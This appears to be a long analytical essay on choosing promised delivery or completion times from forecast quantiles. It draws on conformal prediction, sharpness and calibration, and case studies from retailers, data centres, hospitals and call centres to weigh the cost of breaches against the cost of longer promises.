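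2. Now take the best possible action and the utility level that it reaches with 90% probability. Collect all the outcomes for which it reaches that level. They form a set with a probability of at least 90%, and the action's worst utility within this set is at least that level.

The first step shows that the worst-case value is a valid guarantee, and the second shows that some set gives the best possible guarantee. A decision maker who acts on the right set therefore does as well as one who uses the full distribution.

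Kiyani and colleagues also considered someone who receives prediction sets from elsewhere and knows only how often they contain the outcome on average. They proved that if α is below one half, acting on the worst case in the set gives the best guarantee against the least favourable distribution compatible with that information.

To apply this to a promise, let the utility be −*d* if the organisation keeps a promise of *d* days, and some much lower number if it breaks the promise. Suppose the prediction set runs from 4.4 to 22.8 days. Any promise shorter than 22.8 days would be broken for some duration in the set, so its worst case is a breach. Any promise of 22.8 days or more would be kept for every duration in the set, and the shortest of these has the highest utility, so the worst-case rule gives a promise of 22.8 days, the upper end of the set.

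For a 90% guarantee, the best prediction interval leaves out only the longest durations. It ends at P90 instead of P95, so the promised time falls from 22.8 days to 19.0.

If finishing early also has a cost, the promise with the lowest worst-case cost is earlier than the upper end of the interval. At a cost of 4 per late day and 1 per early day, it is one fifth of the way down from the upper end to the lower end. With a later promise, the worst outcome is the lower end, because the job would finish long before its promised time. For the ten-day job, the shortest interval that contains 90% of outcomes, from 3.1 to 19.5 days, gives the best guarantee. The best promise is 16.2 days, which keeps the cost at or below 13.1 in 90% of cases. The worst-case argument therefore supports promising the upper end only if padding does no harm beyond making the promise longer.

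An average guarantee also allows hopeless quotes again. Kiyani and colleagues' main theorem requires the result to hold in a share 1 − α of all cases combined, and the best plan then gives some cases more coverage than others. With the promise utility above, allocating the coverage is the same calculation as Wein's first problem. In the table's example, the congested jobs would receive no coverage, and their "guaranteed" utility would be that of immediate delivery. Kiyani and colleagues note that their theory extends to guarantees within groups chosen in advance, which is again the remedy for the workshop.

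### When expected cost is the better guide

Kiyani and colleagues used chest X-rays to measure how much the guarantee lowers average utility. A neural network estimated whether each image showed a normal lung, pneumonia, COVID-19 or lung opacity, and a decision rule then chose between no action, antibiotics, quarantine and additional testing. Calibrating the probabilities and then choosing the action with the highest expected utility gave the best average result, but this rule chose no action for more than 60% of patients with COVID-19. The worst-case rule reduced that rate to below 10% with α = 0.02, and its average utility was less than 5% lower.

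That looks like a very good trade, but it depends on the utilities. For a COVID-19 patient, the scoring table gave 0 points for no action and 8 for additional testing. For a healthy patient, it gave 10 and 4 respectively. A missed infection lost 8 points compared with testing, and an unnecessary test lost 6. Someone who considers a missed infection far more serious than that should change the scores, and the expected-utility rule would then lead to more tests. Similarly, if P80 seems too risky for a promise, perhaps the organisation has set the cost of a late day too low.

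Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, explain why a prediction set doesn't give enough information to someone minimizing expected cost. Calculating expected cost requires the probabilities of the outcomes, and the set doesn't show which of its outcomes are more likely. They conclude that a risk-neutral person has no single best way to act on a set, and that the worst-case rule suits people who really are risk-averse, which they think may be a reasonable assumption in medicine.

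For example, a planner who knows only that a central 90% interval runs from 4.4 to 22.8 days cannot work out P80. It is 15.2 days if the duration is lognormal, but below six days if 85% of jobs finish within six days and a few take about three weeks. In the lognormal case, if each day late costs 4 and each day early costs 1, promising 22.8 days costs 37% more on average than promising P80.

Capping the share of late jobs and pricing lateness give the same promised time when the planner sets the interval's probability from the costs. With a critical ratio of 0.8, the interval contains everything up to P80. The promises differ when someone chooses 90% or 95% by convention and the costs imply a different number.

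Hullman and colleagues also suggest fixing the minimum utility that the decision maker needs and then making coverage as high as possible, which reverses the usual order. A shop could do this if its customers will not accept a promise longer than 15 days. It could keep a 15-day promise for the ten-day job 79% of the time, and would have to decide whether that is good enough to offer.

The right objective depends partly on how many promises the organisation makes. A shop that sends thousands of similar parcels pays close to the average cost of lateness every month, so it has little reason to pay for a guarantee on each parcel. A small builder with a single contract that would bankrupt the firm if it finished late cannot average that loss over later jobs, so it has good reason to decide first what risk of bankruptcy is acceptable and then promise the corresponding upper quantile.

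## How forecast precision sets the price of fewer breaches

An organisation can always reduce its breach rate by promising later times, but the number of days it must add depends on how precise its forecast is. The table gives the promise length required for each of five breach rates. It covers the lognormal ten-day job, whose log standard deviation σ is 0.5, and a job with the same median but half the σ.

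| Breach rate | Promise with σ = 0.5 | Promise with σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10.0 days | 10.0 days |
| 20% | 15.2 days | 12.3 days |
| 10% | 19.0 days | 13.8 days |
| 5% | 22.8 days | 15.1 days |
| 1% | 32.0 days | 17.9 days |

Promising a higher quantile reduces breaches but lengthens the promised time, and the last few breaches take the most added time to avoid. With σ = 0.5, cutting the breach rate from 20% to 10% adds 3.8 days to the promise, or about 0.4 days per percentage point. Cutting it from 5% to 1% adds 9.2 days, or 2.3 days per point.

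A more precise forecast allows a shorter promise at the same breach rate. With σ = 0.25, P90 is 13.8 days instead of 19.0, and the breach rate is still 10%. Reducing breaches further also adds less time, only 2.8 days to go from 5% to 1%. A promise with a 1% breach rate is then shorter than one with a 10% breach rate under the less precise forecast.

### Where a sharper forecast comes from

Statisticians call the concentration of a forecast distribution its sharpness. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) argue in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* that a forecaster should make the distribution as sharp as possible, subject to calibration. Without that condition, anyone could produce a sharp forecast by ignoring some of the uncertainty. If a planner assumes that σ is 0.25 when it is really 0.5, the supposed P90 of 13.8 days has a breach rate of 26%.

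A forecast can also be calibrated without being very useful. Gneiting and colleagues give an example with two forecasters, adapted here to completion times. Suppose that expected completion times vary between jobs with a standard deviation of one day, and that each job's actual time varies around its expected time with the same standard deviation. A forecaster who knows every job's expected time promises that time plus 1.28 days, and 10% of jobs are late. Another forecaster knows only the overall record, in which the two sources of variation combine to give a standard deviation of 1.41 days. This forecaster promises every customer the overall average plus 1.81 days, so 10% of jobs are still late but the average promise is half a day longer.

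The work is as variable as before, but the first forecaster's extra information separates quick jobs from slow ones, so the quick jobs no longer need padding that only the slow ones require.

The same can happen with the ten-day job. Suppose that σ = 0.5 describes the spread over all of an organisation's jobs, and that the organisation then finds information, such as job size and current backlog, that explains three-quarters of the variance in log durations. The remaining log standard deviation for each job is 0.25. Jobs still take 11.3 days on average, but the average P90 promise falls from 19.0 days to 15.1. The table's figure of 13.8 days is lower because it is for a job whose own median is 10 days, and some jobs have longer medians.

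The organisation could instead keep the average promise at 19.0 days and reduce its breach rate from 10% to 1.4%. If a late day costs 4 and an early day costs 1, the organisation minimises its average cost by continuing to promise P80, which the sharper forecast reduces from 9.4 to 4.4. Promising the median of the sharper forecast would make half the jobs late and cost 6.1 on average, which is less than P80 cost with the old forecast but 40% more than it costs with the sharper one.

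### Caution and precision at Myntra

A company that changes its forecasting method often changes its breach rate too. *Online Fashion Commerce* (V, Sundaram and Tallamraju, 2021) compared methods for setting delivery dates at Myntra, an Indian fashion retailer. Myntra's old rules added up configured times for the warehouse steps, transport between hubs and the final delivery, with fixed extra time for weekends and holidays. The rules did not adjust when recent deliveries became faster or slower.

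The researchers trained the new models on a few weeks of deliveries, more than a million in total, and tested them on orders placed the next day. The main results cover items already in a warehouse and are averaged over thousands of routes and one week in September. The models forecast only the shipping time. The researchers kept the old rules throughout for the time between order and dispatch.

A promise counted as accurate if the parcel arrived on the promised day or the day before. The last column of the table shows the remaining parcels, which arrived at least two days early.

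| Method | Late | Promised day or day before | At least two days early |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM, quantile regression | 4.68% | 68.10% | 27.2% |
| LightGBM, asymmetric squared error | 5.50% | 61.54% | 33.0% |
| LightGBM with added time | 3.90% | 58.30% | 37.8% |
| XGBoost with added time | 3.82% | 58.13% | 38.1% |
| LSTM with added time | 6.20% | 57.25% | 36.6% |
| Random forest with added time | 3.85% | 55.45% | 40.7% |
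| Prophet, upper end of interval | 2.74% | 40.30% | 57.0% |
| Old rules | 5.63% | 36.56% | 57.8% |

LightGBM and XGBoost build decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, while a random forest averages many separate trees. An LSTM is a neural network for sequences, and Prophet is a time-series tool that models trends, seasonal patterns and holidays. In the rows marked "with added time", a second model lengthened the first model's predictions to keep breaches below a limit.

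With quantile regression, fewer parcels were late than under the old rules, and the share arriving at least two days early fell by more than half. Moving every old promise by the same number of days would have raised one of these shares. The old rules had put much of their padding on parcels that did not need it.

Quantile regression also did better on both measures than the asymmetric squared error, which penalised late errors more heavily. Tuning that penalty did not reliably control the breach rate, as one would expect, because this loss estimates an expectile rather than a quantile.

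The comparison with Prophet is harder to interpret. Its promises had the fewest breaches but were accurate 28 percentage points less often than those from quantile regression. Some of that gap comes from promising a higher quantile, which makes more parcels arrive early whatever the model, and the rest comes from Prophet's lower precision.

A rough calculation can separate the effect of caution from that of forecast precision. If LightGBM's errors follow a normal distribution with the same spread for every parcel, and the promised day and the day before are treated as a two-day window, the quantile-regression results imply a standard deviation of about 0.9 days. Raising the quantile until only 2.74% of parcels were late would then reduce accuracy from 68% to about 61%, compared with Prophet's 40%. On these assumptions, caution explains about a quarter of the gap between the two models. Its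 true share is probably larger, because delivery times have a longer late tail than a normal distribution, so preventing the last few breaches would reduce accuracy further.

For parcels carried by outside couriers, the old rules were more cautious than LightGBM. Under the old rules, 1.24% of these parcels were late and 9.4% arrived on the promised day or the day before. With LightGBM, 3.70% were late and 55.5% arrived in that two-day window. The same calculation suggests that about 40% would have arrived in the window with LightGBM if Myntra had kept the breach rate at 1.24%. By that estimate, about 30 points of the 46-point gain came from better forecasting, and the rest came from accepting three times as many breaches.

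Myntra's accuracy measure also only partly reflects promise length. It counts a parcel that is two days early the same as one that is ten days early, so two methods with identical rows in the table could have produced quite different promised waits. The main results are for ordinary days. On sale days, more shipping promises failed under the new model than under the old rules.

### Comparing forecasts at the same breach rate

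Three of the Myntra models can be compared more cleanly because they had nearly the same breach rate, with between 3.82% and 3.90% of parcels late. LightGBM and XGBoost were accurate for about 58% of parcels and the random forest for 55%. More cautious promises cannot explain this difference of almost three points, but it is small compared with the gap between any of these models and the old rules. Having a model that used recent data on each route, hub and delivery centre mattered more than which kind of decision tree Myntra chose.

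Wayfair looked for the fastest promise at a given on-time delivery rate. Its old method resembled Myntra's. It added up separate components, such as the time a supplier's contract allowed for fulfilling an order, and padded the estimate at several points to avoid late deliveries. Staff had to maintain many of the inputs by hand for more than ten thousand suppliers and warehouses.

The replacement forecasts the whole time from order to delivery, using boosted decision trees and a variant of pinball loss. The two most useful new inputs were simple: the supplier's recent average time from order to shipment and the distance from its warehouse to the customer. The engineers describe the model as fairly standard and attribute most of their progress to understanding the supply chain and finding inputs like these.

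Wayfair also wanted different delivery rates for fast and slow deliveries, although it does not know in advance which group an order will fall into. During training, it set the target probability τ from the delivery time that each past order turned out to have. This works because the derivative of the pinball loss with respect to the promise is 1 − τ for an order that arrives before the promised time and −τ for one that arrives after it. Setting the average derivative to zero gives

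*F*(*d*) = average of τ over the order's possible delivery times.

If the target is 90% for fast deliveries and 80% for slow ones, an order with a 70% chance of being fast gets the 87th percentile of its forecast as its promised time. A single model can therefore move gradually between the two targets.

In Wayfair's final A/B test before launch, the new promises had a delivery rate comparable to that of the old ones, and the gap between stated and actual days fell by about half. An improvement of this size could require halving the log standard deviation, which in the lognormal example reduced the average promise from 19.0 days to 15.1 and the gap from 7.7 days to 3.8, while the average duration stayed at 11.3. Wayfair gives neither the delivery rate nor the number of days, so its position on the curve is unknown. The test is still the best evidence here that sharper forecasts shorten promises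 in live use, because it compared the two methods directly with reliability roughly constant. The model covered small parcels sent directly from suppliers to customers in the United States.

Ye and colleagues measured sharpness as the average width of a prediction interval. One of their methods adds past forecast errors to the prediction for a new order, which gives a 90% interval 3.37 days wide on average. A second method uses only errors from past orders with similar predictions, so the large errors of orders expected to be late no longer widen the intervals for orders expected to arrive on time. This reduces the average width to 3.00 days, and both methods cover slightly more than 90% of outcomes. A third method first estimates the chance that an order will be early, on time or late. Its intervals are only 2.3 to 2.4 days wide, but they cover less than 90% of outcomes, so they are narrower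 partly because they understate the uncertainty.

### Changing only the quantile

Changing the quantile while keeping the forecasting method fixed shows the effect of caution alone. One example is a data-centre system at Meta, Facebook's owner, where the time limit is fixed and the forecast determines how much work to attempt. In *Acela*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2022) studied upgrades to firmware, the software built into hardware components. Each server has a maintenance window, and a scheduler chooses upgrades that are forecast to fit. If they overrun, the server goes offline and the data centre loses capacity. More cautious forecasts make overruns less likely but leave more of the window unused, because the scheduler chooses fewer upgrades.

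In the paper's example, three upgrades take 10, 20 and 21 seconds, and the window is 50 seconds. If each forecast is one second too short, the total appears to be 48 seconds, so the scheduler starts all three, which overrun the window and put the server offline. If each forecast is one second too long, the total appears to be 54 seconds, so the scheduler runs two and leaves the third for the next cycle. The forecasts are equally accurate in both cases.

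Acela forecasts a high quantile of each upgrade's duration. Ding and colleagues chose the quantile for each type of firmware by minimising the percentage error while requiring at least 95% of upgrades in a validation sample to finish within their forecast time. Their data covered three months of upgrades on almost a million servers in seven data centres. They tested the forecasts on the last week of that data, using a scheduler modelled on one in production.

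On one group of servers, boosted trees that minimised squared error had an average percentage error of 6%, and 45% of upgrades finished within the forecast time. Trees that minimised pinball loss had an error of 14%, but 94% of upgrades finished in time, and the share of servers going offline fell from 4% to 2%. In the full test, using the squared-error trees led to 4.28 times as many servers going offline as using Acela, and 2.80 times as much downtime. The algorithm and the data were the same, so nearly all of this improvement came from the choice of quantile.

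The 2022 results give less information about how much work a scheduler gives up to get fewer breaches. The completion measure was the share of finished upgrades that were on servers still online, which was 93% for Acela and 91% for the squared-error trees. It does not count the upgrades that cautious forecasts kept out of the window. A later version of the paper compares Acela with a rule that always predicts the 95th percentile of past durations. The rule was cautious enough, but its errors were much larger than Acela's because it ignored differences between servers and upgrades. A scheduler that used it would leave more of each window empty to get similar protection.

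### How much each change contributed for one retailer

The parcel records of Ye and colleagues let us compare both changes on the same orders. The records run from July 2023 to November 2024, and the researchers kept the last two months for testing. They studied one ground carrier service and left out orders that arrived more than ten days before or after the promised date. The models forecast how far each delivery would deviate from the date the retailer had already promised.

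| Estimated delivery date | Exact day correct | Late orders caught | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing system | 49.5% | 3.8% | 1.01 days |
| Median of the new forecast | 60.2% | 73.4% | 0.54 days |
| Late-weighted quantile of the same forecast | 54.3% | 79.4% | 0.62 days |

The researchers chose the late-weighted quantile by testing different levels on earlier orders. They selected the level that minimised the root-mean-square error over all orders plus half the root-mean-square error over late orders. Raising the weight on late orders moves the estimate to a higher quantile without retraining.

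In the study's main comparison, the share of late orders caught rose from 3.8% to 79.4%. Nearly 70 of those 76 percentage points came from replacing the old system with the median of a better forecast, which also made the estimates more accurate. Moving to the higher quantile added only six points. It raised the average error by 0.08 days and reduced the average error on late orders by only 0.03 days.

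The 3.8% starting point is very low, partly because of how orders entered the test. *Conformal Predictive Distributions for Order Fulfillment Time Forecasting* explains that the retailer had already chosen a warehouse whose expected delivery was acceptable. The old system therefore predicted on-time delivery for most of the test orders and could catch few of the late ones. The six-point gain from the higher quantile does not have this problem, because both estimates come from the same new forecast.

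Catching late orders is also different from keeping promises. If a model predicts a one-day delay and the order arrives three days late, the model has caught the late order, but a promise based on its prediction would still be breached. A model could also catch every late order by predicting that all orders will be late. The comparison omits the share of on-time orders that each method wrongly flagged, which a retailer would need to know before sending delay notices.

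### Sending the order another way

A retailer with a better forecast can also avoid breaches by choosing a different warehouse or carrier, without changing its promises. Ye and colleagues tested this in 50 runs of a simulator built from the records of the Chinese retailer JD.com, with 38,416 orders from six dates. An optimiser chose how to fulfil each order using a forecast distribution for each option, weighing shipping costs, penalties for early and late delivery, and the need to keep stock for later customers.

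With the original forecast, 5.7% of orders were late. A second forecast used a regression model of the same design, but retrained and with its distribution built from past errors on orders with similar predictions. The late share fell to 4.0% and the total cost by 6.7%, with the same optimiser and no increase in lost sales. Fewer late days accounted for 93% of the saving, assuming a penalty of $40 per item per day late.

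The simulation does not separate the effect of sharpness from that of calibration, since the new distribution may have improved in both. The researchers had to use a simulation because a retailer's records contain only the delivery time from the warehouse it used. They say a live A/B test is still needed to measure the real savings.

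## How customers respond to longer promises

How far an organisation should lower its promised quantile to avoid losing orders depends on how many customers would accept "11 days" but go elsewhere if told "19 days".

In *Quoting Customer Lead Times*, Duenyas and Hopp (1995) studied manufacturers whose chance of winning an order falls as the quoted time gets longer. They derived a formula for the best quote when a factory has unlimited capacity, so jobs never queue. When capacity is limited, accepting one order delays the next, and they proved that the best policies have control limits, thresholds at which the firm changes its decision.

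The costs from the ten-day example show what lost orders do to the best quantile. Let *R* be the profit on an order before any cost of lateness or earliness, and let *W*(*d*) be the probability that a customer accepts a promise of *d* days. The average profit from each enquiry is

*W*(*d*) × (*R* − *C*(*d*)).

Suppose each added day drives away a share *h* of the customers who would otherwise have accepted. The profit is then highest when

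*F*(*d*) = (*L* − *h* × (*R* − *C*(*d*))) / (*L* + *E*).

This is the earlier formula with a charge *a* for every promised day, where *a* is now the share of customers lost times the profit per order. The table uses *L* = 4, *E* = 1 and a profit of 100 per order.

| Customers lost per added day | Best quantile | Promise |
|---|---|---|
| None | P80 | 15.2 days |
| 0.5% | P71 | 13.2 days |
| 1% | P62 | 11.7 days |
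| 2% | P45 | 9.5 days |

Losing 2% of customers for each day added to the promise pushes the best promise below the median. The effect is smaller when orders are less profitable. If an order earns only 30, losing 1% of customers per day lowers the best promise only from P80 to P76. A firm with very profitable orders should therefore quote shorter times than a firm with thin margins and the same lateness cost. But their lateness costs are rarely the same, because the firm that earns more per order loses more profit when a disappointed customer never returns.

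### Collage.com's delivery estimates

Sales records alone are a poor guide to *h* because products with long delivery times also differ from others in price, size and popularity. Collage.com, an American shop that prints customers' photos on products such as mugs, avoided much of this problem by changing the delivery estimates on its website without changing its shipping.

Emory Business' *Optimizing the delivery speed promise can boost sales* (2020) describes a study of delivery estimates at Collage.com. Thirteen outside vendors make the company's products, and each order goes to the closest vendor that can make it. Collage.com used to show every customer the same estimate, even though customers near a vendor got their parcels sooner. Halfway through a six-month period that began in September 2016, it switched to estimates based on the customer's distance from the vendor. The promised time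 got shorter in 13.5% of cities, got longer in 58.5%, and stayed the same in the rest. The researchers used difference-in-differences to compare how sales changed in each group of cities.

The 2021 version of *Sooner or Later?* covers 212,340 transactions in 7,090 cities. A promise one day faster raised the number of orders by 0.73%, profit by 2.0% and the value of each order by 3.5%, and a promise one day slower had similar effects in the opposite direction. In the final version's appendix, Cui, Lu and colleagues check the results with a slightly different model. They again find a 0.73% rise in orders for a promise one day faster, with a 4.3% rise in order value. For a promise one day slower, orders fell by 0.5% and order value by 3.6%. Customers mostly responded by changing how much they spent on each order, so a shop that tracks only the number of orders would underestimate the cost of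 a longer promise.

Distance to a vendor determined which cities got a faster promise, so this was not a randomised experiment. The period also included Christmas, so the comparison assumes that the end of the gift season affected near and distant cities equally. The appendix's estimate of the profit gain from a faster promise is imprecise, with a standard error more than half as large as the estimate. The estimated loss from a slower promise is much more precise.

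In the appendix, Cui and colleagues also test whether each added day has the same effect. In the model that allows for a curve, orders fall by 1.8% when the promise is one day slower, 2.5% when it is two days slower and 2.2% when it is three. On these estimates, the first added day accounts for most of the drop. They consider the curvature small overall, and most of their other tests for it were not significant.

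The abstract of the 2024 version of *Sooner or Later?* reports that faster promises also increased product returns and reduced customer retention. Emory Business adds that slower promises lowered customer satisfaction, while faster ones did not affect the satisfaction score.

Collage.com's promises were already very cautious. Cui and colleagues calculated from its delivery records that 1.8% of orders were late, so the promises were at about P98. If the promises had been three days shorter, 13.7% of orders would have been late, compared with 0.6% if they had been three days longer.

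These rates and the profit estimate together give the cost of avoiding each breach. If each extra promised day costs 2.0% of profit, three days cost about the profit on six orders in every hundred. The existing promises avoided 11.9 more breaches per hundred orders than promises three days shorter would have, at a cost of half an order's profit per breach. Adding three more days would have avoided only another 1.2 breaches per hundred orders, at a cost of five orders' profit per breach. The existing promises were therefore the best of the three options if a breach cost the shop between half and five times the profit on an average order.

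### Waits that buyers do not mind

Business customers responded more strongly on average. In *The Nonlinear Impact of Promised Delivery Time on Online Purchasing*, Oblander and Jerath (2025) studied an online seller's quotes to other businesses, using both ordinary records and experimental data. After controlling for differences between customers, products and vendors, they found that shortening the promised time by one day raised demand by 1.82%, as much as a 2.21% discount would have. Demand varied little among promised times of less than a week but dropped quickly beyond that.

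Columbia Business School's *In Delivery Time Battle, Customers Don’t Always Need Faster* describes an earlier version of the study. The seller supplied laboratory equipment to research institutions, and 11.6% of its 44,991 quotes over six months led to a purchase. The estimate in that version was 1.98% per day. The article puts the start of the steep drop at three to four days in one passage and at a week in another, so it is less certain where the drop starts than that there is one.

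Suppose buyers object only to promises longer than a week, so the charge *a* is zero up to day seven and 1 for each day after that, with *L* = 4 and *E* = 1 as before. The best promise is then P80 for jobs whose P80 falls within the week, P60 for jobs whose P60 falls after it, and exactly seven days for jobs in between.

| Median duration (σ = 0.5) | Best promise | Quantile |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 4.6 days | P80 |
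| 5 days | 7.0 days | P75 |
| 10 days | 11.4 days | P60 |

A seller with mostly fast jobs can therefore pad its promised times without losing many sales. For slow jobs, Oblander and Jerath recommend addressing the causes of long delays, such as stockouts. The seller used their results to decide where to open new warehouses.

Furniture buyers may care even less about speed. In a student project with Wayfair at MIT Sloan, each day taken off the delivery time raised the conversion rate, the share of visits that end in a purchase, by only 0.1% of its baseline, and the effect varied by product and customer. Kellogg Insight's *For Home Deliveries, Faster Isn’t Always Better* suggests one reason, which is that customers who have to be at home to receive a delivery care more about getting a convenient day than an early one. The sales lost for each day added to the promise can therefore differ greatly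 between two shops with similar delivery times, so neither should use the other's estimate.

### Patients and callers who wait

In *Under-Promising and Over-Delivering to Improve Patient Satisfaction at Emergency Departments*, Ansari, Debo and colleagues (2022) used machine learning to forecast each patient's wait, then told patients already waiting at a hospital the median, P70 or P90 of that forecast. Announcing the median had no effect on satisfaction. Patients who heard P70 or P90 were more satisfied, and the benefit was largest for P70.

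Ansari and colleagues explain this with two opposing effects. A longer announcement disappoints patients when they hear it and while they wait. When the wait ends, patients compare it with the announcement, and a wait ten minutes longer than announced bothers them more than one ten minutes shorter pleases them.

The cost formula can include both effects. Let each announced minute cost *a* in satisfaction, each minute beyond the announcement cost *L*, and each minute short of it bring a gain of *g*. An early finish is now a benefit, so *g* enters the formula as a negative earliness cost:

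*F*(*d*) = (*L* − *a*) / (*L* − *g*).

If each minute late displeases patients twice as much as each minute early pleases them (*L* = 2 and *g* = 1), the best announcement is P70 when *a* is 1.3, P90 when *a* is 1.1, and the median when *a* is 1.5. If *a* were smaller than *g*, each extra minute of padding would please patients more than it displeased them, and the hospital should announce the longest wait it could. The experiment suggests that patients dislike long announcements enough to rule this out. The researchers tested only three quantiles, so the best one could be well above or below P70.

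The published accounts disagree about how the hospital assigned patients to the announcements. Tuck School of Business' *How to Boost Patient Satisfaction in Emergency Departments* describes staff announcing the 50th percentile to some patients and the 70th or 90th to others. Northwestern Engineering's *Boosting Patient Satisfaction in the Emergency Department* describes four consecutive weeks in which staff announced nothing in the first week, the forecast in the second, the forecast plus 20% in the third and the forecast plus 40% in the fourth.

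The two sets of announcements might be nearly the same. If waits are lognormal with a log standard deviation of about 0.3, P70 is 17% above the median and P90 is 47% above it. But if each announcement was used alone for one week, other weekly changes, such as in crowding or staffing, could also have affected satisfaction. No analysis could then fully separate these causes, and the ranking of P70 above P90 would be weak evidence. The broader finding that patients mind an underestimate more than an overestimate is more secure because it also rests on differences between patients. DePaul University's *Emergency Room Patients’ Satisfaction Grows When They Are Given Wait Times* (2021) reports that patients who waited longer than announced were less satisfied than those who waited equally long after an overestimate.

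Longer promises raised satisfaction at the hospital and lowered it at Collage.com, but the two started from very different quantiles. Moving from the median to P70 spares 20 in every 100 patients a wait longer than announced. Collage.com's promises were already at about P98, so making them longer prevented hardly any late parcels and otherwise just disappointed shoppers with a later date.

Callers can also respond by leaving. *Call Centers with Delay Information* (2011) modelled a call centre that announces a chosen percentile of the waiting time. Some callers hang up as soon as they hear it. Others stay but may hang up later, especially if the wait exceeds the announcement. By choosing a higher percentile, the manager loses more callers at once but fewer after a long wait. It is usually better to lose a caller at the start, since someone who hangs up after ten minutes has wasted that time.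 But a very high percentile also drives away callers whose wait would have been short.

Announcing a wait time also changes it, because callers who leave in response shorten the queue for everyone behind them. A P90 calculated from waits without announcements would therefore be too long, so the 2011 model calculates waiting times and callers' reactions together.

### Lost customers appear later than lost sales

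In *Real-Time Delivery Time Forecasting and Promising in Online Retailing*, Salari, Liu and Shen (2022) used JD.com data to forecast a distribution of delivery times and choose a promised day from it. They forecast with a quantile regression forest, a random forest that estimates a whole distribution from the past orders most similar to a new one. They changed how the trees split the data so that errors in one direction counted more than errors in the other. They then chose the promised day by weighing the costs of promising too early against the costs of promising too late.

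In simulation, these promises raised sales by 6.1% compared with JD.com's own. This gain isn't directly comparable to the 0.73% per day at Collage.com, because it comes from a new forecast as well as new promises and depends on how the simulated customers react to a date. Real shoppers never saw the new promises, so the 6.1% is better treated as a reason to run a live test than as an expected gain.

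Even a live test can mislead if it is short, because a shorter promise brings in extra orders immediately, while customers who receive late parcels may leave gradually over several months. In food-delivery data, *Strategic Expectation Setting of Delivery Time on Marketplaces* found that customers were less likely to use the platform again after a delivery slower than expected, and more likely after a faster one.

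*What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* (Qiu, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system Uber has built to measure such losses. The system compares what customers spend in the weeks after late orders with what they spend after on-time ones. It assumes that lateness is random among orders with the same recorded features, such as time of day and basket size. Uber keeps its real estimates confidential, so the researchers tested the method on a simulated market of 100,000 customers. In the simulation, an order counted as late if it arrived at least 20 minutes after the quoted time, and a late order made the customer less likely to order again for a while.

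In the simulated experiment, half of the customers got a faster dispatch system that reduced the share of late orders by about four percentage points. They spent 0.9% more than the others in the first week, about 4% more by the fourth and 5.8% more in weeks 14 to 17. The researchers chose how strongly the simulated customers reacted, so the 5.8% is not evidence of how real customers would respond. The slow build-up is still a good reason to distrust a two-week A/B test in which a shorter promise wins, because the effect of late orders on spending may take longer to appear.

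Historical records, by contrast, can overstate the benefit of fewer delays. When the researchers compared spending after late and on-time orders without adjustment, they overstated the benefit more than tenfold, because the two groups also differed in day of the week, distance and preparation time. After they weighted the orders to balance these differences, their estimates were between 92% and 96% of the true effect. A shop that estimates *L* from its own complaint or repeat-purchase records needs a similar correction, or it will add far too much padding.

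Reputation makes the best promised time harder to calculate as well as to measure. *Lead time quotation when customers are sensitive to reputation* modelled a firm whose past delivery performance affects future demand. A counterexample in the paper shows that increasing a given factor does not always lengthen the best quote. Because the model was also complicated, the researchers recommended three approximate rules, which came close to the best profit in their computations.

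### Customers who subtract the padding

Debo, a researcher on the hospital experiment, expects padding to stop working once patients figure it out. In the Tuck School of Business article, he argues that if a hospital always adds 30 minutes to the wait times it announces, patients will eventually subtract 30 minutes.

Cui and colleagues use the same idea in their model of shoppers. A shopper expects a parcel to arrive at the promised time plus a correction, which is negative for a retailer that usually delivers early. If shoppers subtracted one more day for each added day of padding, their expectations would always match the true delivery times, and the promise would have no effect on sales.

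Collage.com's sales changed with the displayed estimates, so its shoppers had not fully corrected for them within a few months. People who order photo gifts once or twice a year have little chance to learn. Sales at an American clothing retailer are evidence that customers do learn from experience. The retailer opened a distribution centre that sped up deliveries to western states, but did not announce the change. *The Value of Rapid Delivery in Omnichannel Retailing* found that online sales rose by 1.45% for each business day saved. The increase was gradual, and one of its two main causes was that customers learned from their own orders.

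Customers who learn that parcels usually come early are less put off by a late promised date, but they are also disappointed when a parcel comes later than they have learned to expect, even if it arrives before the promised date. Padding meant only to create pleasant surprises will therefore become less effective with regular customers. It will still reduce refunds and contract penalties, because those depend on the promised date.

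Customers with a deadline also have good reason not to subtract padding from the promised time. A shopper who needs shoes for a wedding wants a date the parcel is very unlikely to miss. If the shop promises P90 and the shopper subtracts the usual padding, they are left with the average delivery time, which is much less useful for planning.

Customers also find it harder to correct for the margin in a promise set at a quantile than for a fixed 30 minutes, because the margin varies from job to job. For the ten-day job, P90 is 7.7 days above the mean if the log standard deviation is 0.5, but only 2.7 days above if it is 0.2. A customer who subtracts the same number of days from both promises will expect the unpredictable job too late or the predictable one too early. The organisation can spare customers this guesswork by stating the probability with the date, for example "nine out of ten orders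 like yours arrive by June 26".

### A critical ratio for Collage.com

Collage.com's figures can be turned into a best quantile with a few assumptions. Set the profit on an average order at 100, so that each promised day costs 2.0. Assume that this cost is the same for every added day, that it leaves out the cost of late parcels, and that shoppers go on responding as they did in the study. Assume also that an early parcel costs the shop nothing and that each late day costs a constant amount *L*. The best promise then satisfies

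*F*(*d*) = (*L* − 2) / *L*.

When *E* is zero, only lost sales limit the padding. If lost sales were also zero, the critical ratio would be 1, and the shop should promise a date late enough that every parcel would arrive on time.

| Cost of each late day, as a share of an order's profit | Best quantile | Breach rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | P50 | 50% |
| 10% | P80 | 20% |
| 20% | P90 | 10% |
| 40% | P95 | 5% |
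| 111% | P98.2 | 1.8% |

The last row shows Collage.com's existing breach rate. On these assumptions, its promises were right only if each late day cost slightly more than the whole profit on an order. That is possible if late parcels often lead to returns or drive away regular customers. If a late day cost a fifth of an order's profit, the shop should have shortened its promises until 10% of parcels were late. The cut would have been less than three days, since a three-day cut would have made 13.7% of parcels late.

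The best promise depends heavily on the profit estimate. With *L* at 20, it is P95 if each extra promised day reduces profit by 1% and P80 if the reduction is 4%. The standard error in the appendix is large enough to allow either figure.

Cui and colleagues did a fuller calculation, in which a weight η represents the long-term value of a customer. With η at 10, the best promise was two days shorter than the existing one. With η at 20, it was one day shorter, which raised customer lifetime value by 0.33%. Above 22, the existing promise was the best. Like the simpler calculation, this suggests that Collage.com was too cautious unless losing a customer was very expensive.

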